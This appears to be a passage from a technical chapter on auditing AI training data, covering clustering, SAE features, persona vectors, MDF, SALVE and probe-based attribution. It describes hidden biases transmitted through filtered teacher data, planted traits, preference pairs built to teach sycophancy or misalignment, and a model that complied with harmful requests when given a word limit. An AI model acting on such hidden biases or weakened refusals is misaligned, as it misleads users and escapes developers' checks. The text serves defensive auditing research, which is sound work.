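Clustering is an older way to make a large set readable. It usually has four steps:

1. An embedding model computes an embedding of each example, often with more than a thousand numbers.
2. The auditor chooses a number of groups, *k*. An algorithm called k-means places *k* centres among the embeddings, assigns each example to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.
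3. A language model reads some examples from inside each cluster and some from outside, and writes a name for the cluster.
4. The auditor compares how large the clusters are and how the responses in them behave, for example how often they refuse.

If 3% of all responses are refusals but 40% of the responses in a cluster about phones are, someone should read that cluster. The number of clusters, *k*, determines which patterns can stand out. With 100 clusters, the average cluster in Tülu 3's data would contain about 9,400 examples, and the 250 or so prompts about false inventions would make up less than 3% of it. With 5,000 clusters, the average cluster would contain 188 examples, so those prompts could fill a cluster of their own, but someone would have to read 5,000 cluster names.

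A cluster may also have no clear meaning. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Datasets in Words* that the usual method doesn't guarantee that people can interpret its clusters. One check is to have a language model sort the examples again using only the clusters' names, then count how many return to their original cluster. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports the results of this check on 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. In a cluster named as problems about counting objects, 98% of the solutions returned, compared with only 42% in one about time, distance and speed.

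### Why style forms no cluster

An embedding mixes topic, tone and format in the same numbers, and topic usually dominates. Suppose two topics lie at −3 and +3 on one axis, and two styles at −1 and +1 on another. If k-means makes two clusters, splitting by topic leaves every example at a squared distance of 1 from its centre, while splitting by style leaves it at 9. K-means minimizes the total of these distances, so it splits by topic. Adding clusters separates the styles only after each topic has its own cluster, and a post-training set has thousands of topics.

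Ordinary embeddings grouped the maths solutions by subject: time and speed, money, and counting objects. The researchers then instructed an embedding model to represent each solution's style of reasoning, but it produced almost the same three groups. Similarly, a formal question about history will be grouped with other history questions, and a formal request for code with other coding requests, so no cluster will contain both.

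*Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023) lets the user state in words what the clusters should be about. This helps an auditor only if they already know what to ask for, for example because they suspect that style matters.

### Clustering descriptions instead of examples

Murray and colleagues tried embedding whole prompts and found that meaning and form were hard to separate. TURF, the tool that traced Tülu 3's odd behaviors to its training data, avoids this problem by splitting each example into short descriptions before embedding.

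A language model first listed ten attributes of each prompt in the training set, such as "uses formal vocabulary", and ten of each response, such as "provides code examples". An embedding model turned each attribute into 4,096 numbers, and k-means sorted the roughly 9.4 million prompt attributes into 25,000 clusters. "Informal tone" and "casual register" ended up in the same cluster, even when the prompts were about different topics. The response attributes were not clustered.

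TURF then takes a prompt and response in which the trained model misbehaved, and looks for the feature of the prompt that set off the behaviour:

1. A language model lists ten attributes of the faulty response without knowing what the fault is. A second model, which does know, picks the three most responsible. When Murray and colleagues gave both tasks to one model, it tended to repeat the complaint ("didn't follow instructions") instead of describing the response.
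2. For each of the three, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response attributes in the training set.
3. It looks up the prompts that those training responses answered, and counts how often each cluster of prompt attributes occurs among them.
4. It assigns each attribute of the faulty prompt to its nearest cluster. The attribute whose cluster has the highest count is the suspected trigger.

For Tülu 3's unrequested code, the response attribute was "provides extensive code examples", and the cluster for highly formal and elaborate vocabulary got 831 hits out of 1,000. For the claim that Ai2 had made other companies' models, the cluster for questions about an AI model's creator got only 212, though that is nearly as many as the 220 prompts about Tülu 3's identity in the whole set.

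Writing the descriptions takes most of the computation. With one call for each prompt and one for each response, 940,000 examples need 1.88 million calls, plus 25,000 to summarize the clusters. At 1,000 tokens per call, that is about 1.9 billion tokens. The 18.8 million embeddings take up about 154 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The computation grows only in proportion to the size of the set, whereas asking a model to compare every pair of examples would take about 440 billion calls. Describing a random tenth of the set would take less computation, but the sample would include only about 25 of the prompts about false inventions.

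### Is 831 out of 1,000 a lot?

How informative a high count is depends on how common the attribute is in the rest of the training set. An attribute such as "is written in English" would get a high count for almost any behaviour. The formulas in the appendix of Murray and colleagues' paper rank clusters by the raw number of hits, without correcting for this.

Dividing by the cluster's share of all prompts would turn the count into a lift. If 2% of all prompts were in the formal cluster, 831 hits would mean a lift of about 42, but if 60% were, the lift would be only 1.4. Murray and colleagues don't give the share, although the concentration of "elucidate" in one coding chunk makes a high lift plausible. The correction would need no more calls, because TURF has already assigned every prompt attribute to a cluster.

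Even a high lift doesn't show that a cue is spurious. In another example, a user asks for an explanation of mergesort in ten words or less, without code, and the model responds with code anyway. The attribute "mentions a programming concept" got 847 hits, though such a mention is often a good reason to write code.

TURF also needs a failure to start from, so it can only be used after a model has been trained. Developers could use its descriptions before training by clustering the response attributes too and calculating the lift for every pair of prompt and response clusters. With 25,000 prompt clusters and 25,000 response clusters, that would be 625 million tests, which would require the corrections for multiple testing. Murray and colleagues suggest combining TURF with methods that search the data for correlations, but they did not try it.

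### Proposing differences and checking them

Another approach is to show a language model samples from two datasets, ask how they differ, and test its answers on texts it wasn't shown. The datasets could be two chunks, refusals and other responses, or chosen and rejected responses. The method goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022), which used GPT-3 to propose descriptions. The prompt had room for only five texts from each dataset. Random texts might not have shown the difference, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the datasets apart and chose from the texts it classified most confidently. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how the two groups differed, and the researchers collected 60 candidate descriptions.

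A second model, the verifier, checked each description against a larger sample, one text at a time. For a description *h* and datasets *A* and *B*, the result of such a check can be written as

*D*(*h*) = (share of *A* for which *h* is true) − (share of *B* for which *h* is true)

With 500 new texts from each side, the standard error of *D* is at most 3.2 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

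On 54 pairs of datasets, a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on its own produced a description similar to a human one 7% of the time. Fine-tuning the model and re-ranking its proposals with the verifier raised this to 61%, and to 76% with a larger GPT-3. Zhong and the other researchers also used the system to find shortcuts in datasets. *early 2022 paper round up*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists describing how teacher evaluations differ by gender as another application, which is close to the reference letters.

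*Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) describes a version that lets the user state a goal, such as comparing the side effects that patients report for two drugs. Its proposer reads up to 25 texts from each of the two datasets. The proposer often describes a dataset as a whole, so GPT-3 rewrites its statements as claims that can be true or false of a single text.

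That rewriting limits the method to properties that can be checked one text at a time and then counted, such as "mentions nausea". It can't test whether one dataset repeats itself more than another, or whether a dataset's texts together describe one particular person, because these aren't true or false of any single text. The method therefore suits finding skewed content and cues, but not facts that are meaningful only in combination.

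In 2024, Zhong, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to clustering, with each cluster defined by a statement such as "discusses the US election". Their algorithm first finds a useful direction among the embeddings and sorts the texts along it. A language model then writes candidate statements about what the texts at one end have in common, and the algorithm keeps those that best match the direction. It repeatedly replaces the least useful statement. On encyclopedia entries with known categories, it recovered "school" and "film" almost exactly, but for "artist" it found "music", which matched the true category poorly.

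### Labelling text with a model's own features

All these methods depend on a language model mentioning the right feature. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a long list of features that nobody had to propose. While a language model reads a token, its internal activity at a given layer is a list of numbers, *x*, that mixes many concepts together. The SAE converts *x* into a longer list, *a*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

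*a* = *σ*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *W*₂*a* + *b*₂

Here *σ* is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* so that *x̂* is close to *x*. Training also penalizes the SAE for using many entries of *a* at once, so most are zero for any given token. Each entry, called a feature, then tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as mentions of dogs. To label a feature, a language model compares ten passages that activate it with ten that don't.

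*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to analyse data. A "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes each text, and an SAE with 65,536 features records the highest value each feature reaches on any token. The result is an embedding in which most entries have names. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text or the one that will train on it.

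The researchers compare two datasets by subtracting each feature's frequency in one from its frequency in the other. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's responses contained tables 38 percentage points more often than any other compared model's, which would matter to someone using it to write training data. The table shows how many million tokens such comparisons took. In the alternative methods, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed the differences between responses to the same prompt, and the researchers then summarized or clustered its lists.

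| Comparison | SAE | Lists, summarized | Lists, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several models | 3.5 | 25.3 | 27.5 |
| Two related models | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| One model with and without a system prompt | 7.4 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

The saving is largest with several models because the SAE processes each response once and reuses the result. The SAE isn't always more accurate than GPT-5, though. It scored 0.80 to GPT-5's 0.78 at recovering the tone of responses that had been rewritten in a known tone, but 0.75 to GPT-5's 0.90 on film descriptions with known genres.

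The SAE had a clearer advantage in finding correlations. The researchers hid ten texts among 990 ordinary ones. Some were in Croatian with many emojis, some explained the rules of baseball in slang, and some gave conservative views on economics in an academic tone. The SAE found these correlations. A language model that read all 1,000 texts at once found them only when the texts were in certain orders, even with randomness in its output turned off.

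The method ranks pairs of features by normalized PMI, which divides the PMI by −log *P*(both features) so that the maximum is 1. It then drops pairs whose labels mean similar things, such as "dog" and "pet". In one experiment the researchers kept only pairs above 0.6. Normalized PMI works well for features that nearly always occur together but, like mutual information, it gives rare cues a low score. For "elucidate" and the coding chunk, the PMI is 2.9 bits but the normalized score is only about 0.32, and it would rise only to 0.35 if every use of the word were in that chunk.

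The researchers used this method to find the link between maths prompts and "I hope it is correct" in Tülu 3's data, which a language model given the same task had missed. The phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that wrote the data. The trained model also used it in answers to some coding questions, mainly those with several parts and a named character. But the phrase is far more common than many cues. For example, a sample of the same size would contain only two or three of the prompts about false inventions.

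SAE features also allow clustering by style. When the researchers kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", the maths solutions separated into those that used "first" and "then", those that used "so" and "since", and those that only calculated. As with goal-driven clustering, someone had to choose the topic of the features.

### What raters rewarded in seven datasets

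Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, adapted SAEs to preference data. For each pair of responses, they subtracted one response's embedding from the other's. They then trained a small SAE on these differences, so that each feature represents a way in which the two responses differ. They needed only 32 features per dataset, with about four active for each pair.

GPT-5 wrote five candidate descriptions of each feature, each from five pairs in which the feature was strong. For each description, GPT-5 mini then read 300 other pairs and recorded which response fitted it better. Movva and colleagues kept the description that correlated best with the feature, and dropped the feature if the correlation was not significant after a Bonferroni correction. On average, they kept 19.6 of the 32 features. The scoring takes 32 × 5 × 300 = 48,000 calls per dataset, regardless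 of the dataset's size.

They then estimated how each feature affects the raters' choices with

*P*(first response chosen) = σ(*α* + *βz* + *γℓ*)

where σ is the same function as in DPO, *z* is the feature's value and *ℓ* is the difference in length. Including *ℓ* prevents a feature from looking important just because it goes with longer answers.

The features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same data, so they capture much, but not all, of what a model could learn from the labels. In data from LMArena (the current name of Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset, raters preferred refusals to responses that went along with violent or illegal requests. A developer who combines these datasets gives the model contradictory training signals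 about refusals.

Another result seems to reflect an accidental cue. In a dataset called Community Alignment, raters were 34 points less likely to choose responses that emphasized sustainability, although three quarters of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the questions. A model trained on these pairs might learn to avoid the topic even when a user asks about it.

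To test a remedy, the researchers also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the changed data scored 46.2% on a safety test, up from 8.9%. Guessing would give 25%. The model's other scores hardly changed.

This method also has gaps. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The features describe only the responses, so a habit limited to one subject, like the praise in Dolci's physics answers, could be averaged away. Bhalla and colleagues instead used features of a language model to compare chosen and rejected responses.

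### When the descriptions are wrong

A language model asked how two datasets differ will usually name a difference, even if the datasets are random halves of the same set. Testing each proposed difference on new examples removes most of the false ones, provided the new examples are typical, unlike those shown to the model, which are often chosen because they are extreme. An auditor can also split one dataset at random, run the whole procedure on the halves, and count how many proposed differences pass the test.

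A description can pass a significance test and still be inaccurate. With 300 pairs and 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass Movva and colleagues' test, and a description that weak leaves most of the feature unexplained. They recommend treating descriptions as a starting point and reading examples with high and low values of the feature.

Results can also change with the wording of the instructions or the order of the examples, as happened with the hidden Croatian texts. Auditors can check for this by repeating the analysis with different wording, order and random seeds, and keeping the findings that recur. Movva and colleagues repeated their analysis of HH-RLHF with another embedding model and another seed, and generally found features that closely matched the originals. Their method also seems to find more than prompting alone. They compared it with Inverse Constitutional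 AI, in which a language model reads individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain the choices. Of the 50 features each method produced, 43 of theirs significantly predicted preferences, compared with 28 from the prompting method, which missed the preference for unsafe responses on LMArena.

Blind spots that the describing model shares with the model that wrote the data are harder to rule out. If both treat a certain kind of flattery as normal politeness, the describing model may never mention it. A verifier from the same family may also miss it, so agreement between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models. Planting known patterns in the data gives a more independent test, but it only covers patterns that someone thought to plant.

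People can check some of this. Raters for Community Alignment had explained some of their choices in writing. Of 5,000 explanations, 60.4% matched at least one feature active in the rated pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features, though a language model did the matching. Three outside researchers rated 41 of 47 features helpful and all 47 understandable. These results suggest that the reported features are real, but they can't show which ones are missing. Auditors could look for missing features by reading the strongest examples of those that failed the description test, since a feature may be real even if no model described it well.

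SAEs can have gaps for more ordinary reasons. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features in the Llama SAE had no label, possibly because Goodfire, which built it, had removed many features related to harmful content. A safety audit would need those features. For some signals, no description would help. Number lists from an owl-loving teacher model would be labelled as lists of numbers, just like those from a teacher with no favourite animal.

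## Reading the data through the model to be trained

The effect of a training set depends partly on the model being trained, so someone who reads only the data can't fully predict it. Suppose every response in a set ends with an offer of further help. Training on it will barely change a model that already ends most of its answers this way, but it will change a model that never does.

Before training, an auditor can instead run the data through the model and measure which way the examples would push the model. This requires recording the model's internal activity, which developers can do with their own models but outsiders can do only with open ones.

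### Trial runs

The obvious way to learn what a dataset does to a model is to train the model on it and test the result. A trial run takes less compute because it uses a sample of the data, a smaller model or LoRA. It measures the change directly, so it doesn't require a theory of how data changes a model.

For a small dataset, a trial run may be all an auditor needs. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on two datasets designed to shift its preferences. The runs took 42 and 28 minutes on one graphics processor. A dataset with millions of examples requires far more compute, and each way of reducing it can give a misleading result. A small sample may contain too few examples of a rare pattern, a smaller model may not learn facts that a larger one would, and LoRA can pass on a teacher model's preference when full fine-tuning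 doesn't.

Tests after a trial run also find only the behaviours someone thought to test for. If a safety score falls, the developer still has to work out which examples caused it, and Goodfire points out that Dolci has about 260,000 preference pairs to check. Retraining without each of Tülu 3's 19 SFT parts in turn would take 19 more runs.

A developer could also start the real run and stop early. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) compares two ways to estimate the final result of fine-tuning. One uses the data and the model before fine-tuning, and the other adds signals from the start of training, such as early losses and gradients. The methods described next leave the model's parameters unchanged.

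### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed screening data with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. An auditor can find one in four steps:

1. Define the trait in plain language. *Steering at the Source* (2026), for example, defines sycophancy as putting user satisfaction first through praise and agreement.
2. Collect responses to the same prompts with and without the trait.
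3. Run all the responses through the model and record its internal activity at one layer.
4. Subtract the average activity for the neutral responses from the average for the responses with the trait. The difference is the persona vector, *v*.

To screen a dataset, the auditor has the model write its own response *y*′ᵢ to each prompt *x*ᵢ, and compares it with the response *y*ᵢ in the dataset. The average projection difference is

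(1/*n*) × Σ ⟨*v*, *a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) − *a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*′ᵢ)⟩

where *a* is the model's internal activity and the angle brackets again stand for the inner product. A positive result means that the dataset's responses show more of the trait than the model's own.

Suppose the responses in a dataset average 3 along the direction for flattery. If the model's own responses also average 3, the difference is 0, and training shouldn't make the model more flattering even though the data is full of flattery. If its responses average 1, the difference is 2, and the auditor should expect training to make it more flattering.

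*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) derives this score, the projection difference, from influence functions, which use gradients to estimate how a model would change if training gave one example slightly more weight. The derivation makes several simplifications, one of which ignores how the effect of a parameter update varies between the training prompt and the test prompt. The score should therefore work best when the training data resembles the test questions.

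Their experiments fit this expectation. They built four datasets, each with half good examples and half that contained one kind of flaw, which was strange opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school maths. They ranked the examples by several methods, removed the highest-scoring ones, retrained the model and had a language model rate how evil its answers were. Projection scores did better than influence functions when the bad examples were opinions or medical advice. They were less reliable for the maths mistakes, which have little in common with questions that reveal an evil character. A simpler score, ⟨*v*, *a*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)⟩, which leaves out the model's own responses, sometimes failed completely. A method that combines persona vectors with gradients ranked the examples best but was the slowest.

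| Method | Seconds for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Simple projection, without the model's own responses | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Persona vectors combined with gradients | 1,170 |

At these speeds, computing the projection difference for all of Tülu 3's SFT examples would take about 37 hours, and influence functions would take nearly 13 days. The two slowest methods also need a compute-heavy calculation beforehand, which the table doesn't include. Testing for more traits would add little to the 37 hours, because the auditor can reuse the recorded activity.

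Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2–3% are toxic. Training on the English part raised a base model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the simple projection ranked as safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. Some of the reduction in the evil score may come from using less data, since that score rose with the amount of data.

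Averaging across examples should let a persona vector detect a lean too faint to notice in any one of them. These experiments don't show whether it does, because a careful reader could have rejected most of the bad examples individually. They also test how well the scores rank examples, which is easier than predicting how strong a trait will become.

A persona vector measured before training is useful only if the direction still corresponds to the same trait afterwards. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it can. Directions extracted early in OLMo 3's pre-training still produced the same traits in the finished assistant.

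### Testing features in preference pairs

Persona vectors can only measure traits that someone has named. Bhalla and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare chosen and rejected responses on thousands of features at once. They trained the SAE on the internal activity of the model that was about to go through DPO, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had already been through SFT. An SAE often splits one behaviour into many narrow features, so they grouped features that tend to be active together. The analysis then had four steps:

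1. Sort the preference pairs into 512 groups by the features that appear in either response, ignoring which response was chosen. Half of the groups had at most 401 pairs.
2. For each pair and each feature group, count +1 for a feature that is active only in the chosen response and −1 for one that is active only in the rejected response. The average is the pair's score.
3. Subtract the average score of all other pairs from the average score within a group of pairs.
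4. Repeat the calculation on two halves of the data and drop any difference whose sign changes. Rank the rest by the smaller of the two results.

Ignoring the labels when sorting the pairs avoids a circular argument. If the researchers had grouped pairs by how the chosen response differed from the rejected one, a later test for differences would only have shown the differences used to form the groups. Comparing each group with all other pairs corrects for general differences, such as chosen responses being longer and therefore activating more features.

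For example, suppose the features for web links score 0.05 on average across the dataset but 0.30 in a group of 400 pairs about sensitive topics. If the group's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, their average has a standard error of 0.025, so the difference of 0.25 is ten standard errors from zero. The auditor would predict that DPO will make the model add links when discussing these topics. The two halves of the data would have the same sign half the time by chance alone, so the ranking removes more flukes than the sign check does.

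A second version of the analysis starts from the prompts. It selects the prompts that most strongly activate a group of features, such as features for speculative physics, and tests whether the chosen responses to these prompts differ from the rejected ones in an unusual way. This version is well suited to finding cues because it links a kind of prompt to a kind of response.

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues had the model answer prompts from Dolci before and after DPO, and measured how much each feature group changed. The version that starts from responses had an *R*² of 0.9, meaning its predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes. The version that starts from prompts reached 0.58, partly because many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data. But it found the praise for nonsensical physics, the invented links and the strange fan fiction.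 Ai2 notes that researchers already knew to test for harmful compliance, but nobody would have thought to test for the fan fiction.

The 0.9 applies to one model and one dataset. The predictions and the outcomes came from the same SAE and from prompts in the training set, so the figure doesn't show how far a change spreads to other prompts. It also excludes behaviours for which the SAE has no feature.

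Bhalla and colleagues also planted known traits, including cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence and constant talk of goblins, in 5% of the SFT and preference data. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in about half of its responses, and several changes to the training reduced this. But the researchers had already built a direction for each trait from separate examples, so the experiment tested ways to reduce the traits, not whether the analysis could find them. Goodfire reports that the analysis also identified the planted goblins, but gives no detection rate. An auditor could find goblins by counting words, so a planted tendency to avoid taking sides would be a harder test.

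### Adding the average of the data

Wang and colleagues proposed a method called Manipulating Data Features (MDF), which imitates the effect of training while the model answers questions. They run the untrained model on the training examples, record its internal activity at the last token of each one, and average the results:

*h* = (1/*n*) × Σ *h*ᵢ

They then ask the model test questions, such as what its favourite animal is, while adding a multiple of this average to its internal activity:

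*a*′ = *a* + *αh*

They do this at every layer. If the model names pandas more often than usual, they predict that training on the data will have the same effect.

They tested MDF on data from teachers told to love pandas, the United Kingdom, Ronald Reagan or New York City. People and language models had removed any example that seemed related to the target. GPT-4o found no sign of bias in the remaining examples, even when its instructions explained subliminal learning and listed signs of admiration for Reagan.

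The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each target. The last two columns convert the percentages to changes in odds, where a probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1.

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted by MDF | Actual change in odds | Predicted change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% | × 2.8 | × 2.2 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | × 2.2 | × 2.6 |
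| Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% | × 593 | × 2.7 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% | ÷ 89 | × 1.6 |

MDF predicted a similar, modest increase in the odds for all four targets. Its predictions for pandas and the United Kingdom look accurate because those two happened to change by about that much. It did not predict that training on the Reagan data would make the model name Reagan in almost all its answers.

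The prediction for New York got the direction of the change wrong. The model's preference for the city also collapsed, to 0.8%, after training on neutral data, so the cause was probably a general effect of fine-tuning. The New York data did make the model name the city more often than the neutral data did. MDF imitates the content of the data but leaves out such general effects of training.

Wang and colleagues chose *α* in a way that makes the results look better than an auditor could expect. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the result that showed the strongest sign of the bias while the model stayed coherent. Selecting for the strongest sign of a preference makes the method unlikely to predict that the preference will weaken. The choice of *α* also makes a large difference. With 32 of the Reagan examples, MDF predicted 18.8% at *α* = 1, 21.4% at *α* = 2 and 3.2% at *α* = 3. They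 also counted changes below a threshold as no change, and the threshold varied between models and tasks. An auditor would have to set both *α* and the threshold without knowing the outcome.

MDF did no better at ranking datasets by how much they weakened the model's safety. Before training, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe responses to 40.75% of a set of attack prompts.

| Training data | Unsafe responses after training | Predicted by MDF |
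|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, with safety topics | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Harmless instructions, without safety topics | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

MDF correctly predicted an increase for all four datasets, but the two sets of instructions it rated riskiest turned out to be the safest. The test used 200 attack prompts with ten responses each, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

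MDF took between 10% and 27% of the time needed for fine-tuning, and it could predict an increase from as few as four Reagan examples. However, every example in these datasets came from a teacher with the bias. Wang and colleagues did not test mixtures of biased and unbiased examples, which they expect to be harder. If only 5% of a set carried the bias, the bias would contribute 20 times less to the average, and raising *α* to compensate would also amplify everything else in the average.

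### Finding the prompt that explains the data

Hu and colleagues use a search to suggest what the data would teach. Their method, SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), looks for the system prompt under which the untrained model would have been most likely to write the whole dataset.

If a teacher with system prompt *s*\* wrote the responses, the average loss of the same model under any prompt *s* is

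loss(*s*) = *H* + KL(*p*ₛ\* ‖ *p*ₛ)

Here *H* is the entropy of the teacher's responses, which doesn't depend on *s*, and KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the model's outputs under the true prompt and under *s*. The divergence is never negative, so no prompt has a lower loss than the true one. Under mild conditions, every other prompt has a higher loss.

Suppose a prompt about loving cats makes the teacher write 7 with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4. The average loss on the numbers it writes is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.673 under that prompt, 0.693 under a default prompt that makes both numbers equally likely, and 0.754 under a prompt about dogs that reverses the probabilities. The differences are small for one number but become clear over thousands of lists.

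Trying every possible prompt is out of the question, so SALVE searches in two steps:

1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 embeddings that don't have to correspond to real words. Gradient descent adjusts them to fit the data while the model's parameters stay fixed. Researchers call the result a soft prompt.
2. It asks the model, with the soft prompt in place, to repeat its system prompt. The model often falls back on something generic, so SALVE builds the answer one sentence at a time. It keeps four partial prompts, samples 16 possible next sentences for each, and measures the loss of all 64 candidates on 256 training examples. It keeps the best four and repeats this for 12 rounds.

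The researchers tested SALVE on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, running five searches per animal. SALVE named the right animal in 18 of the 20 searches. LARGO, the method it builds on, did so in 7, and the seven other methods did so in none. One of those seven used GPT-5.4-mini to suggest prompts based on some of the lists, which gave readable but generic instructions. Most of the others produced gibberish. A simpler version of SALVE, which samples complete prompts and keeps the best, also got 18, so the soft prompt seems to matter more than the sentence-by-sentence search on these lists.

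One prompt recovered from the cat data describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats". When the researchers used the recovered prompts as system prompts, the model named the teacher's animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompts. An auditor can therefore both read a recovered prompt and test what it does.

When Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on their mixtures of biased and unbiased lists, it began to name the animal at about the concentration of biased lists where training began to change the student's preference. That concentration matters most to an auditor, but the test covered only mixtures made entirely of number lists.

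SALVE recovered the animal much less often when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. In about a third of all runs, one of its candidate prompts named the animal, but it selected another with a lower loss. A steering vector can change a model in ways that no short text describes, so a more general prompt may fit the data better.

The researchers also applied SALVE, with the DPO loss, to preference pairs selected to teach sycophancy or misalignment. For almost all the student models, at least one of three searches produced a prompt that often let another language model guess the trait. Prompts recovered from random pairs almost never led to a correct guess. But some of the recovered text was invented. For example, one prompt from the sycophancy pairs combined a promise to give only compliments with a remark about carbs.

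The search also takes a lot of compute. Twelve rounds of 64 candidates on 256 examples require about 197,000 evaluations, in addition to training the soft prompt. The students in these experiments trained on 10,000 lists ten times, which is 100,000 training passes, and each pass takes more compute than an evaluation. For a dataset this small, SALVE therefore saves little or nothing compared with a trial run. However, it can suggest what to test for, and the compute needed to score candidates doesn't grow with the dataset.

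A single prompt can express only the strongest effects of a dataset. The best prompt for all of Tülu 3's SFT data would probably describe a helpful assistant and leave out the roughly 250 prompts about false inventions. Hu and colleagues suggest dividing the data and giving each part its own prompt. They tested only datasets built to have hidden effects, so it is unclear how often SALVE would raise a false alarm on ordinary data.

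### Tracing a habit after training

After training, a similar comparison can show where a model's behavior came from. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studied one such behavior in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from Ai2. After DPO, the model complied much more often with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a request for false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. Without the word limit, it refused such requests both before and after DPO.

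The researchers generated 150 prompts that the model refused before DPO and complied with afterwards. They ran both responses to each prompt through the pre-DPO model and averaged the differences in its activations to get a direction representing the shift from refusing to complying. They then calculated the same difference between the chosen and rejected responses in each of the 378,000 preference pairs, and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences matched this direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

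They confirmed the result by changing the data and repeating DPO:

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove data written by the four worst of 20 models | 84% |

Swapping the labels slightly reduced the model's score on school maths, but removing the pairs did not. Once the direction was known, ranking the pairs cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model as judge. Both of the more expensive methods did better than this ranking when the fewest pairs were removed.

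This method can't predict what training will do because it needs responses from the model after DPO. Before training, an auditor could have written compliant and refusing responses by hand and used the difference as a persona vector, but only if they already suspected that a word limit could weaken refusals. Tracing is useful when the habit has already shown up in testing or use and the developer wants to prevent it in the next run.

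Goodfire also looked for habits without choosing one in advance. It compared changes in the model's responses to random user prompts with differences within random preference pairs. One resulting cluster showed greater compliance with harmful requests. The method still required the trained model, and the researchers don't claim it would have identified the role of the formatting instruction.

### Choosing a method

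The four predictive methods differ most in what the auditor has to know before starting.

| Method | What the auditor must supply | Cost | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors | A description of each trait | 142 seconds per 1,000 examples | Ranked examples in half-bad sets, but less reliably when these were unlike the test questions |
| SAE tests | An SAE for the model, but no suspected trait | One pass over the data, plus training and labelling the SAE | Worked on a real preference set, but less accurately for rare kinds of prompt |
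| MDF | Test questions and a value for *α* | 10–27% of the time for fine-tuning | Untested |
| SALVE | No suspected trait | About 197,000 evaluations, plus training the soft prompt | Worked on diluted number lists while they still affected the student |

SAE tests have the best evidence on realistic data and can find effects that nobody expected, so they are the natural starting point for preference data. Bhalla and colleagues also built a version for SFT data, which has no rejected responses, but the *R*² of 0.9 doesn't apply to it. For SFT data, a developer with a list of worrying traits can start with persona vectors. SALVE is better suited to data that another model wrote, especially when applied to one chunk at a time, because a single teacher may have given the whole chunk the same bias. MDF's predictions are too uncertain to replace a trial run.

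Averages over a whole dataset can hide a habit limited to one subject, such as the praise for nonsensical physics. An auditor could average the projections separately for each kind of prompt, similar to the SAE analysis that starts from prompts. MDF could detect the habit only if its test questions included physics, and SALVE only if it found a prompt that mentions physics.

Facts that reveal something only in combination may be even harder to detect. A single distance to "City 50337" doesn't identify the city, so the untrained model's internal activity when reading it probably won't indicate Paris, and averaging that activity over thousands of distances may not help. SALVE might in principle do better, because a system prompt identifying the city as Paris would make all the distances easier to predict, but Hu and colleagues did not test it on such data.

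## How well audits have done when tested

Researchers who test an audit method usually know what is wrong with the data because they put the flaw there, whereas a developer with a new training set doesn't know whether it has a flaw. A few studies come closer to the developer's position by having people or models look for an effect without knowing what it is.

### Why approving every example can't certify a dataset

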